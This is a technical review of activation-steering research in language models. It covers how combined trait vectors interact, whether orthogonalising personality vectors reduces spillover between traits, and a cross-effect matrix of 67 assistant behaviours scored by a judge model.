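The paper proposes a method that uses a single rotation for all the target traits. For each trait, it builds a plane from the trait direction and the main remaining axis of variation between replies with and without the trait. It merges these planes into one subspace. At each new token, it finds the traits whose directions the activation points against and combines those directions into a target, weighting each by how strongly the activation points against it. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to that target and leaves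 the rest unchanged. Optionally, it also pushes the activation further along the trait directions.

The experiments used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, five tones, such as casual and expert, and five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). A judge scored each target tone or trait from 0 to 10. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding one vector raised the average trait score from 1.29 to 2.89. Adding two vectors at once raised it only from 1.66 to 1.69, while rotation reached 3.44. Tones were easier to steer in pairs. Adding two vectors raised the average tone score from 5.07 to 6.00, and rotation reached 6.44.

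A weak dose is unlikely to explain why the summed vectors failed to shift the traits. The researchers had recalibrated the dose for each combination to keep the text coherent, which could have made it too weak. But in a separate sweep on Qwen, no dose of the summed vectors raised the average score across trait pairs above 2.16, compared with 2.13 without steering. Coherence fell from 90.1 at half the standard dose to 45.8 at the full dose and 6.0 at double.

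It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from rotation, because the method also skips tokens that already express the trait and intervenes at every layer, while the baseline adds its vectors at only a few. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers rotated toward empathy and sycophancy separately, either in sequence or by combining the two results. Sycophancy stayed between 1.88 and 2.00, against 1.94 without steering, while the joint rotation raised it to 3.44. Preserving the activation's length is therefore not enough to steer both traits. The order of the separate rotations also mattered, because rotations in overlapping planes do not commute. With full rotations, empathy reached 6.75 when its rotation came first and 7.31 when it came last.

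Joint rotation also weakens as more traits are added. *ORBIT* summarises balance with a geometric gain, which is the geometric mean of the changes in the target traits, given a negative sign if any trait fails to improve. For the trait set on Llama 3.2 3B, this gain fell from 4.36 with one trait to 2.32 with two and 0.99 with three.

### Directions for a combined target

All these methods build the combined intervention from single-trait vectors. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts a direction for the combination itself and measures how much of it the single-trait vectors explain. The traits are eight styles of thinking from Jung's typology, such as introverted thinking (Ti) and extroverted intuition (Ne). Psychologists dispute the typology, and the study uses it only as a set of labels.

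Three models played more than 2,100 fictional characters and filled in a questionnaire that scores each style. The vector for a single style, $u_1$ or $u_2$, is the difference in average activations between the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. The vector for a pair, $u_{12}$, is computed the same way, with the characters ranked by the sum of their two scores. Least squares then gives the weights that bring $w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2$ closest to $u_{12}$, and the residual is the length of the difference between the two. When $u_{12}$ has length one, a residual of 0 means that the single vectors reproduce it exactly, and a random vector of the same length in its place would leave a residual of about 1.

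Fitting each joint vector with the vectors of its two components left an average residual, over twelve pairs, of 0.38 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 on Qwen3-8B and 0.19 on Gemma 3 4B. Using the vectors of two unrelated styles instead left 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38. A residual of 0.38 in the first fit means that about 86% of the joint vector's squared length lies in the plane of its two components. The fit on Gemma is less impressive than it looks, because for half of the pairs one component's vector accounted for nearly all of it.

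The residual could represent something the model uses only for the combination, or it could be sampling noise, because each vector comes from only 20 characters and the joint ranking selects different ones. Extracting the joint vector separately from two halves of the data would show how large the noise is, but Zai and colleagues did not report this. They also did not test whether steering with the fitted sum has the same effect as steering with the joint vector. Many different vectors can have the same effect on a trait, so a residual of 0.38 may have a large effect or none.

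### The steering Hessian

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates the second derivatives that determine $I$ at small doses, using a behavioural loss $L(v)$. The loss is based on a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. $L(v)$ is the average over prompts of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model steered with vector $v$ starts its reply with that token. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $v$. At $v = 0$, with $L$ as the score, it is the $H$ in $I \approx a^\top H b$.

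It splits into two parts:

$$H = \alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[ J^\top S J + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} \nabla^2 z_k \right].$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $J$ is the Jacobian from the injection layer to the logits, $\ell$ is the loss on one prompt, and $S$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$ with respect to the logits. If the downstream map is linear, the second part is zero but the first part is not, because a log-probability is a nonlinear function of the logits. Two vectors can therefore fail the additivity test on a log-probability even in a linear network. Using the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities as the score avoids this, because it equals the difference between their logits.

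The sharp directions of $H$ are the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, along which the loss curves most. Azizi and colleagues estimated 40 eigenvalues for each of 36 combinations of model, task and layer, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The cosine would predict interactions if $H$ were a multiple of the identity, but $H$ is far from that, since the largest of the 40 eigenvalues was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest.

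A small shared component along a sharp direction can then affect the interaction between two vectors more than the angle between them does. Suppose $H$ has an eigenvalue of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in every other. Two orthogonal unit vectors, each with a component of 0.1 along the sharp direction, interact by about $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 and no sharp component interact by $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. In the experiments, the 15 sharpest directions accounted for 1 to 5% of the squared length of a typical steering vector. Removing the components along those directions left a vector with a cosine above 0.974 to the original, so few researchers comparing trait vectors would notice the difference.

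Azizi and colleagues did not steer with two vectors, so any conclusion about pairs is an inference from their measurements. They claim that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour. They projected each steering vector onto its sharp directions, steered with the result, and found the target token less likely than an opposing token on 53 to 100% of inputs. But their measure, as they define it, does not subtract the unsteered preference, so a model that already favoured the opposing token would count as reversed even if the vector had no effect. Curvature alone also cannot explain a reversal, because it contributes equally to the loss for $v$ and for $-v$. Their curvature estimates seem more reliable than their claim about reversal.

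### Why single-trait measurements miss pair effects

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) shows that gradients and single-vector experiments are not enough to predict $I$ in general. Suppose a bilinear unit computes the score $x_1 x_2$ in a model whose stream starts at $(0, 0)$. The gradient there is zero, and steering along either axis alone has no effect on the score. A score that is always zero gives the same measurements, so more single-vector data cannot distinguish the two. Steering along both axes at once can, because it changes only $x_1 x_2$.

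The remedy is to measure combinations. With $n$ components, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 45 for ten traits. If only a few pairs interact, a researcher can take fewer measurements by changing many components at once and solving for the few effects that fit the results. In an artificial system with 64 components and four real effects, two of them interactions, Erramilli recovered the effects from 64 to 72 combined measurements, whereas measuring every pair would have taken 2,016.

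An operator with access to gradients can estimate $I$ with less computation. Adding a small $a$ changes the score's gradient by approximately $Ha$, and the dot product of that change with $b$ estimates $I$. For a given score, one extra gradient per trait is therefore enough to estimate $I$ for every pair that includes the trait, but only at doses small enough for the second-order approximation to hold.

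Interactions of this kind can be large in a trained model. Erramilli tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a book to someone, where the model should continue with "Bob". Earlier researchers had identified three main attention heads that write the correct name and eight backup heads. Disabling the main heads lowered the margin of "Bob" over "Alice" by 0.463 logits, and disabling the backups lowered it by 0.350. Disabling both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the two separate effects. This experiment removed heads instead of adding trait vectors, but the test for additivity is the same.

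Whether an interaction appears also depends on which components a researcher chooses. Erramilli tested a small transformer, compiled from a known program, that detects an A followed by a B. A linear sum of the "previous token is A" and "current token is B" features explained about half of the detector's variance, and adding their product explained all of it. When the components included the finished "A then B" feature, a linear sum was enough. If a language model has a similar feature for a combination of traits, a joint vector could capture it while the sum of two single-trait vectors missed it. This is one possible explanation of Zai and colleagues' residual.

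### Where adding vectors works

Additive composition works in some settings. Erramilli found that an additive model, after a simple correction for the size of the interventions, predicted refusal in Qwen2.5-7B with an $R^2$ of 0.983 on held-out interventions. Adding pair terms did not detectably improve the predictions. Feng and colleagues raised agreeableness with almost no change in extraversion while holding an extraversion vector fixed. Zai and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues (2026) in which adding nearly orthogonal vectors worked. But *ORBIT* cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who found naive addition of several vectors "largely unsuccessful".

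The size of the combined steering vector probably distinguishes these results better than the angle between the two vectors does. Feng and colleagues held one vector at a dose of 1, while Zeng and colleagues used 2.5 for both. In Subbiah and colleagues' experiments, unit-norm combinations stayed coherent, but combinations built from individually tuned doses did not.

Traits that a model shows by default also still appeared in most combinations, and tones combined better than traits that safety training discourages, such as deception and evil. Contradictory content could explain some failures, since a reply can hardly be sombre and humorous throughout, but evil and sarcastic seem compatible and still collapsed when combined.

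There is little evidence that orthogonality itself helps. We can attribute success with nearly orthogonal vectors to the angle only if overlapping vectors fail at the same doses. Subbiah and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing this, and orthogonalising made no clear difference in it.

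## Personality steering: vector overlap against measured spillover

When Subbiah, Hall and McKeown steered two writing preferences at once, making the vectors orthogonal did not clearly help. Steering one trait at a time is a simpler way to test whether the cosine predicts spillover. A researcher makes a set of trait vectors orthogonal, steers with each one alone, and scores the other traits to see whether spillover has fallen. Most of these tests use the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

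### Six versions of the same five vectors

The most complete test comes from Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, who worked with Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. For each trait they took the difference of means between texts labelled high and low on the trait, computed it at every layer, and combined the results into one weighted average. They steered with these raw vectors and with five altered sets:

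- Gram–Schmidt takes the vectors in a fixed order and subtracts from each one its components along the earlier ones.
- Selective orthogonalisation does the same, but only for pairs whose cosine exceeds 0.5 in absolute value.
- Soft projection subtracts only half of the shared component from those pairs.
- Symmetric orthonormalisation adjusts all five vectors together, in no particular order, until every cosine is zero.
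- Soft whitening is meant to be a milder form of the symmetric method, but the paper's diagnostics list cosines of zero for it too, and its results are nearly the same.

The model answered questions from a standard personality questionnaire under positive and negative steering of equal strength, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. The contrast is the score under positive steering minus the score under negative steering, so it cannot exceed 4. Each cell below gives the contrast on the steered trait, then the largest contrast on any other trait.

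| Steered trait | Llama, raw | Llama, symmetric | Ministral, raw | Ministral, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
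| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | 0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

Even when every cosine was zero, steering Llama toward openness changed extraversion and neuroticism by 3.0 points each, slightly more than it changed openness. The largest off-target contrast fell in seven of the ten rows, but its average size only went from 3.1 to 2.9 on Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 on Ministral. The on-target contrasts hardly changed. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that geometric independence does not guarantee behavioural independence.

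Contrasts near 3 are also close to the top of the scale. If the dose pushed the ratings to their limits, the underlying spillover could have shrunk more than the ratings did. A sweep over smaller doses would have tested this.

### How much overlap the methods removed

Symmetric orthonormalisation makes the new vectors orthogonal to one another, but it does not make them orthogonal to the directions that the researchers extracted. Put the raw unit vectors in the rows of a matrix $D$, so that $G = DD^\top$ holds their cosines. The new vectors are the rows of $D' = G^{-1/2}D$. Their mutual cosines are $D'D'^\top = I$, but their cosines with the raw vectors are

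$$D'D^\top = G^{-1/2}G = G^{1/2},$$

which is not the identity unless the raw vectors were already orthogonal.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used the same extraction method and lists the raw cosines. The highest is 0.682, between extraversion and openness. If these were the only two vectors, the new extraversion vector would have a cosine of 0.93 with the old one and 0.37 with the old openness vector. If the model responds to openness along a direction close to the raw one, more than half of the overlap would remain.

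The raw cosines also predict the spillover rather well. Across the twenty ordered pairs of traits, the off-target contrasts on Llama after symmetric orthonormalisation correlate at 0.94 with the raw cosines from the earlier paper. Neither paper makes this comparison, and the earlier one does not name the model behind its cosines, although most of its experiments use Llama 3 8B. Much of the agreement comes from neuroticism, which opposes the other four traits in both sets of numbers. Without it, the correlation over the remaining twelve pairs is 0.70. Yet setting the cosines to zero barely changed the spillover, possibly because the altered vectors remain close to the raw ones, or because a third factor, such as traits that occur together in the training text, produces both the cosines and the spillover.

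Gram–Schmidt removes more overlap for some pairs than for others. A vector late in the order becomes exactly orthogonal to the span of all the earlier raw vectors, while the first vector keeps its full overlap with the raw versions of all the later ones. The next table averages the absolute off-target contrasts over all twenty ordered pairs. Bhandari and colleagues report the full set of contrasts only for the altered vectors, so the table has no row for the raw ones.

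| Version | Largest remaining cosine on Llama | Average off-target contrast, Llama | Average off-target contrast, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft projection | 0.53 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Selective | 0.47 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Symmetric | 0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Gram–Schmidt | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

On Llama, Gram–Schmidt cut average spillover by about a quarter compared with the symmetric method, while keeping on-target contrasts about the same size. Steering conscientiousness moved openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by at most 0.22 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 under the symmetric method. Steering agreeableness moved the other traits by 0.7 to 1.9 points instead of 2.4 to 3.1. The two methods differed little on Ministral.

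The paper dismisses Gram–Schmidt because it reversed two traits on Llama, where steering toward conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0 points and steering toward extraversion lowered it by 3.1. It attributes this to the order of subtraction destroying the vectors' meaning. A simpler explanation is that the calculation flipped the vectors' signs, as common numerical routines for it can do. The reversed contrasts are as large as the normal ones, and the diagnostics list a "signal retention" as low as −1.00, which means an exact reversal if it is a cosine with the raw vector. Negating the dose would correct a flipped sign. If the signs were flipped, the Gram–Schmidt result on Llama is the best evidence in the paper that overlap contributes to spillover.

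### Why a zero cosine at one layer settles little

Orthogonalisation changes only $v_i$ in the first-order effect $r_j^\top J v_i$, so it removes spillover only if the new vector happens to be orthogonal to $J^\top r_j$. Spillover after orthogonalisation is therefore unsurprising, but its presence doesn't show that the later layers caused it.

Two details of Bhandari and colleagues' method make their result harder to interpret in these terms. Each vector is a weighted average over layers, but the method adds it at only one or two layers, chosen for the trait and the prompt. A cosine of zero between two averages does not imply that the extraversion vector is orthogonal to the openness direction at the layer where it is added. The method also projects the vectors onto a shared subspace, a step that *Activation-Space Personality Steering* introduced because three components explained 96% of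 the variance among the five Llama vectors. If the subspace has fewer than five dimensions and the projection came after the orthogonalisation, the five vectors added to the model cannot all have been orthogonal, because a space cannot contain more mutually orthogonal vectors than it has dimensions. The paper does not say which step came first.

Bhandari and colleagues scored only the finished text. A researcher could settle both points by recording the residual stream at the injection layer and several layers later, and measuring how far steering moved it along each trait's direction at each of those layers. If the openness component is zero at injection and large ten layers later, the later layers couple the traits. If it stays at zero while the openness rating rises, either the model detects openness along another direction or the rating is wrong.

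### The cost in fluency and steering strength

With raw vectors, Llama's fluency ratings for openness were 5.0 under positive steering and 3.8 under negative steering. They fell to 4.1 and 3.2 after soft whitening, to 4.3 and 2.8 after Gram–Schmidt, and to around 4.4 and 2.8 under the other three methods. The ratings for conscientiousness fell from 4.8 and 3.5 to 4.3 and 3.1, and those for extraversion fell the most, from 4.9 and 4.3 to 3.8 and 3.6. Bhandari and colleagues infer that the traits share components that fluent writing depends on, and that orthogonalising the vectors removes those components.

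This inference is shaky because the raw-vector ratings come from the earlier paper instead of a new run, so some of the drop in fluency may reflect differences between the two experiments. Soft projection changed the vectors least, with a signal retention between 0.85 and 1.00, yet it reduced fluency on openness about as much as full orthonormalisation did. If lost components caused the damage, soft projection should have done the least.

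*Activation-Space Personality Steering* uses selective orthogonalisation in response to a drop in steering strength, but gives no figure for the drop. Its threshold of 0.5 alters only two of the ten pairs in its matrix: extraversion with openness (0.682) and agreeableness with neuroticism (−0.554).

The later experiment did not reproduce the drop, since symmetric orthonormalisation left the average on-target contrast on Llama at 3.1. The choice of method may explain the difference. The earlier paper attributes the drop to poor retention of each trait's own signal, and in the later experiment Gram–Schmidt retained at most 0.63 of that signal, while the symmetric method retained 0.83 to 0.94. Orthogonalising can therefore weaken steering, but how much probably depends on how far it moves each vector.

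Selective orthogonalisation also shifted spillover between traits without reducing it overall. On Llama, steering extraversion with the selectively altered vector moved neuroticism by only 0.1 points, compared with −3.1 for the raw vector, but it lowered conscientiousness by 1.75 points, compared with 0.4 under the symmetric method. On Ministral, the selectively altered vector for extraversion still lowered neuroticism by 2.1 points.

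### Whether the judge or the questionnaire links the traits

Some of the measured spillover could come from the scoring. The questionnaire has ten questions on openness, nine each on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and eight each on extraversion and neuroticism. Almost all the contrasts from steering openness are multiples of a tenth, those from steering conscientiousness or agreeableness are multiples of a ninth, and the rest are multiples of an eighth. This pattern suggests that the judge rated all five traits from the same eight to ten replies, which answered questions about the steered trait only.

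If so, each figure is based on very few replies, and the paper gives no error bars. In this set-up, one impression can also easily affect several ratings. For example, an enthusiastic answer to a question about trying new painting techniques is evidence of openness, but a judge who must also rate extraversion has only that same enthusiasm to base the rating on.

Psychologists call this tendency the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of language models that grade essays, measured how much each judge's ratings of different qualities correlate beyond what real differences between the essays explain. This residual correlation averaged 0.26 across twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In a follow-up that used the same scoring scheme for models and people, no model judge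 had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

These figures come from essays rather than personality ratings, so they are only a rough guide. If a judge's halo effect carried about a quarter of a change in one trait over to its ratings of the others, an on-target contrast of 3.1 would produce spurious off-target contrasts of about 0.8. The average off-target contrast on Llama after symmetric orthonormalisation was 2.2, so a halo effect could account for a good part of the spillover, but probably not most of it. It also does not easily explain why steering Llama toward conscientiousness lowered extraversion by 1.1 points while raising agreeableness by 2.6, since a general good impression should have raised both.

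Traits also change together in sample replies. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* includes a reply about a semester essay from a model steered away from conscientiousness. The reply first proposes winging it and copying from the internet, then says that everyone fails, that its head hurts and that it wants to sleep. A human reader would probably also rate it as more neurotic. But the reply is barely coherent, so the change in neuroticism may come partly from steering strong enough to damage the text.

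Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, also found that steering one Big Five trait changed others, without using a language model as the judge. They steered 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and scored replies with small classifiers trained on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). The pattern of changes did not match the one psychologists expect in people, where agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. These results make it unlikely that a language-model judge alone creates the links between traits. But classifiers can also confuse traits, particularly here, because Blas and colleagues trained each one on the same statements they had used to derive that trait's steering vector.

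Bhandari and colleagues did not steer with random vectors of the same length as a control. Their contrast partly makes up for this, because subtracting the negatively steered score removes any effect that is the same in both directions, such as a general loss of coherence. It does not remove the effect of a random direction that raises agreeableness at a positive dose and lowers it at a negative one. Contrasts of 3 points would be surprising from random vectors, but those of half a point or less, like extraversion's effect on conscientiousness in Llama, could easily be noise.

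### Overlap that depends on the extraction

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compared three sets of traits in three model families. The vectors for traits from two established personality tests, the Big Five and Myers–Briggs, were nearly orthogonal. Their effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors spans, was 97 to 99% of the number of vectors. For an ad hoc set of traits, it was 85%. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the design of the trait framework and less on the model. Removing the remaining overlap with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization produced "negligible behavioral change".

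That result is weaker evidence against the cosine as a predictor of spillover than it appears. On one common definition of effective rank, five vectors at 97% of the maximum have a typical cosine of about 0.09. Gram–Schmidt hardly changes vectors this close to orthogonal, so their behaviour would stay about the same whether or not overlap causes spillover. Only the ad hoc set had enough overlap for removing it to matter, and even that overlap was modest.

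The Big Five vectors in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* have an effective rank of only 58% by the same definition. Both papers used the Big Five, so the workshop paper's explanation cannot account for this gap. The difference more likely comes from how the researchers extracted the vectors.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, show that the overlap between trait directions can depend on the extraction method, even within a single model. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then recorded its activations while it replied to ordinary questions in character. When they fitted a direction for each trait by linear regression on the characters' scores, the five directions overlapped little. When they instead took the direction along which activations varied most, the directions for different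 traits tended to align.

The regression directions are probes, so a low cosine between them does not imply a low cosine between the difference-of-means vectors for the same traits. Frising and Balcells also averaged the activations of all characters with the same trait score. Ten questions rated from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different totals, so each regression had at most 41 data points to fit thousands of weights. Such a regression has infinitely many exact solutions, and the cosine between two trait directions depends on which solutions the software returns.

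Other extraction choices can also change the cosines. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* standardised the activations before taking the difference of means, which changes the angles between vectors just as the gains in a normalisation step do. It also used the activation at the last token of labelled texts, whereas Feng and colleagues averaged over whole replies. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes when the model plays a different persona during extraction. Sampling noise also makes vectors look more independent than they are, because the random errors in two vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other.

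Summaries of this literature can hide how mixed the measurements are. Zai and colleagues contrast the "orthogonalized vector algebra" of Feng and colleagues with Bhandari's finding that the Big Five directions are dependent. But Feng's group reports a cosine of 0.751 between its vectors for calm and dependable, and −0.714 between calm and careless. Both are larger in absolute value than any cosine in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. A threshold such as 0.5, chosen for one group's vectors, therefore has no fixed meaning for another's.

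### A high cosine with a small secondary effect

The tests so far check whether spillover disappears when overlap does. There is much less evidence for the opposite failure, a large overlap with little spillover. The main example comes from Feng and colleagues, whose vectors for nervous and careless have a cosine of 0.601. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with the nervous vector alone and scored both traits from 0 to 100.

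| Dose of the nervous vector | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At a dose of 2, carelessness rose by 15.4 points and nervousness by 83.8, so the secondary effect, the rise in carelessness, was 18% of the primary one. At a dose of 1 it was 24%. Feng and colleagues call the secondary effect predictable, because it has the same sign as the cosine, and small enough to manage. When they added the nervous vector to the inventive one, carelessness rose by the sum of the increases each vector produced separately, 7.7 and 0.7 points.

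The cosine predicts the sign of the spillover correctly, but comparing two effects of the same vector does not test whether it also predicts the size. That requires comparing the nervous vector's effect on carelessness with the careless vector's effect. At a dose of 1, the careless vector raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8. At a dose of 2, the nervous vector has a component along the careless direction equal to $2 \times 0.601 \approx 1.2$ times the nervous vector's length. If the two vectors are about equally long, this exceeds a full dose of the careless vector, so the cosine would predict a carelessness score above 80. The measured score was 18.2. The nervous vector would have to be far shorter than the careless one to explain that gap, and the paper does not report their lengths.

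The scoring suits the question better than in Bhandari's experiment. The unsteered careless score of 2.8 matches the one Feng and colleagues report in their test of the careless vector, so they apparently used questions written to bring out carelessness. The score was also near the bottom of the scale, so it had plenty of room to rise. But the human experts who checked the judge rated each reply only on the trait being steered, so nobody has checked how the judge rates carelessness in a nervous reply. Like Bhandari's, this experiment had no random-vector control.

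The larger problem is that this result covers one direction of one pair in one model. Feng and colleagues did not report the effect of the careless vector on nervousness, which could be much larger or smaller. Of the other pairs with high cosines in their matrix, calm and dependable would make a poor test because both traits start too close to the ceiling. Outgoing and careless would work better, with a cosine of 0.635 and an unsteered careless score near zero, but the paper gives no careless scores for a model steered with the outgoing vector. By comparison, the finding that spillover survives orthogonalisation rests on twenty ordered pairs in each of two models, though it is uncertain what the judge measured and how orthogonal the injected vectors were.

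## Side effects among 67 behaviours, and a forecast of them

The personality experiments cover at most twenty ordered pairs of traits in each model, and it is unclear how much the judges conflated those traits. Ong and colleagues measured more than 3,000 ordered pairs in each of three models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B) and ran several controls on the judge. They then compared the results with the cosine and a forecast based on the first-order formula $r_j^\top J v_i$.

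### Building the cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours are habits of an AI assistant, such as empathy, thoroughness, humour and strictness in refusing requests. For each one, the researchers wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations for the two prompts at the last token, scaled to length one. The researchers added each of a model's vectors at the same layer.

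The researchers express the dose as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream at that layer. For each vector, they chose the widest range of doses that kept the text coherent, which meant that perplexity rose by at most 20% and replies did not become too repetitive. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the unsteered model. The largest allowed dose was between 0.008 and 0.06 on Gemma 3 4B, depending on the vector, between 0.02 and 0.1 on Gemma 3 12B, and between 0.3 and 0.8 on Qwen. Qwen therefore received much stronger steering relative to its activations than the Gemma models did.

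The researchers tested each of the 67 vectors at five doses on 96 prompts, with four random samples per prompt at each dose, which gave about 128,000 replies. The prompts come from six contexts and give each behaviour a chance to appear without asking for it. For example, a borderline request allows for refusal without mentioning it. In a trial run, the researchers kept a set of prompts only if steering moved the intended behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other. If this rule biased the results, it probably made spillover look smaller.

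A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the score on behaviour $j$ against the dose of vector $i$. The average slope across prompts is $M_{ij}$, one entry of the cross-effect matrix. Row $i$ contains the effects of vector $i$ on each behaviour, and column $j$ contains the effects of each vector on behaviour $j$.

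Testing each of the thousands of entries at the usual 5% level would produce well over a hundred false positives, so the researchers instead controlled the false discovery rate, which keeps the expected share of false positives among reported effects at 5%.

### How common and how lopsided the side effects are

The table counts only validated vectors, those that reliably moved their own behaviour in the intended direction.

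| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Ordered pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of these above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |
| Pairs coupled both ways with opposite signs | 39 | 95 | 53 |

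The size of each side effect is the change in the judge's score over the vector's full range of doses. Most are modest on a four-point scale, but some are large. On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative (offering suggestions the user did not request) by 1.09 points, and steering toward minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. Most of the variance follows the trade-off between elaborate and terse replies described earlier.

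Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other in both directions, the two effects have opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases, as with thoroughness and disclosure of uncertainty. Sampling noise could produce such pairs, so the researchers required both effects in a pair to pass a one-sided test together. All 39 pairs passed on Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data passed on Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 passed on Qwen. The researchers also split the prompts into random halves 200 times. Both signs held in both halves for 95 to 100% of the opposite-sign pairs, about the same rate as for pairs with matching signs.

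The opposite signs are unlikely to come from the judge mistaking one behaviour for another, because steering either would then tend to raise both scores, which would hide opposite signs.

The cosine is also symmetric, so when two behaviours affect each other with opposite signs, it must get one of the two signs wrong. Such unavoidable errors make up 9 to 13% of the effects among these mutual pairs, and the cosine could still be right about the other 87 to 91%.

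The behaviour the judge measured explains 34 to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the behaviour the researchers steered explains only 5 to 15%. Some behaviours shift no matter which one the researchers steer, while others hardly shift. In the first-order formula, this corresponds to gradients $g_j$ of very different lengths, and the cosine does not depend on those lengths.

### Controls on the judge

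The side effects don't seem to come from disturbing the model in just any direction. A random vector changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal dose, and the typical significant effect is about thirty times larger. But the check covered only six entries of the matrix and one random seed, so it can't show much about how random vectors vary.

Reply length is a more serious worry, because the main pattern in the matrix involves longer and shorter replies, and a judge might score longer replies higher on many behaviours. The researchers estimated from unsteered replies how each score depends on length, subtracted that effect from the steered scores and recomputed the matrix. The main pattern then accounted for 71 to 76% of the variance, up from 56 to 65%. A general preference for long replies therefore does not seem to create the pattern. Steering probably changes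 how much the model elaborates, and the judge scores the extra content.

They also tested whether the rubrics create the side effects:

- Similarity between the texts of the rubrics explains only a few per cent of the matrix.
- Some behaviours almost never score high together in unsteered replies. These pairs make up 12 to 17% of the significant side effects, which is almost exactly their share of all pairs.
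- When the researchers rebuilt the similarities between behaviours from the judge's scores on unsteered text, those similarities had no predictive value for the matrix.

Correlations between the language-model judges' scores and one human rater's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across fifteen behaviours. The four that met the criterion were detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies. With only 20 replies per behaviour, each correlation is imprecise, and the machine-drafted starting point may have raised agreement. The matrix is good evidence about which side effects language-model judges detect, but it is much less certain that users would notice the same ones.

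### How much of the matrix the cosine explains

To test how well the cosine predicts side effects, the researchers set aside all pairs that involve one behaviour and fitted a straight line from cosine to side effect on the rest. They used the line to predict the side effects for the pairs they had set aside, then repeated this for every behaviour. The held-out $R^2$ is the share of the variance in side effects that these predictions explain.

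The researchers also tried two changes to the cosine. The first, whitening, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction on ordinary text, which shrinks the directions with the most natural variation. The second removes the component that the steering vectors have most in common, because vectors that all point partly the same way have high cosines for reasons unrelated to any one pair.

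| Predictor | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.061 | 0.009 | 0.194 |
| Raw cosine, shared component removed | 0.056 | 0.231 | 0.029 |
| Whitened cosine, best setting | 0.215 | 0.232 | 0.17 |
| Whitened cosine, shared component removed | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.032 |

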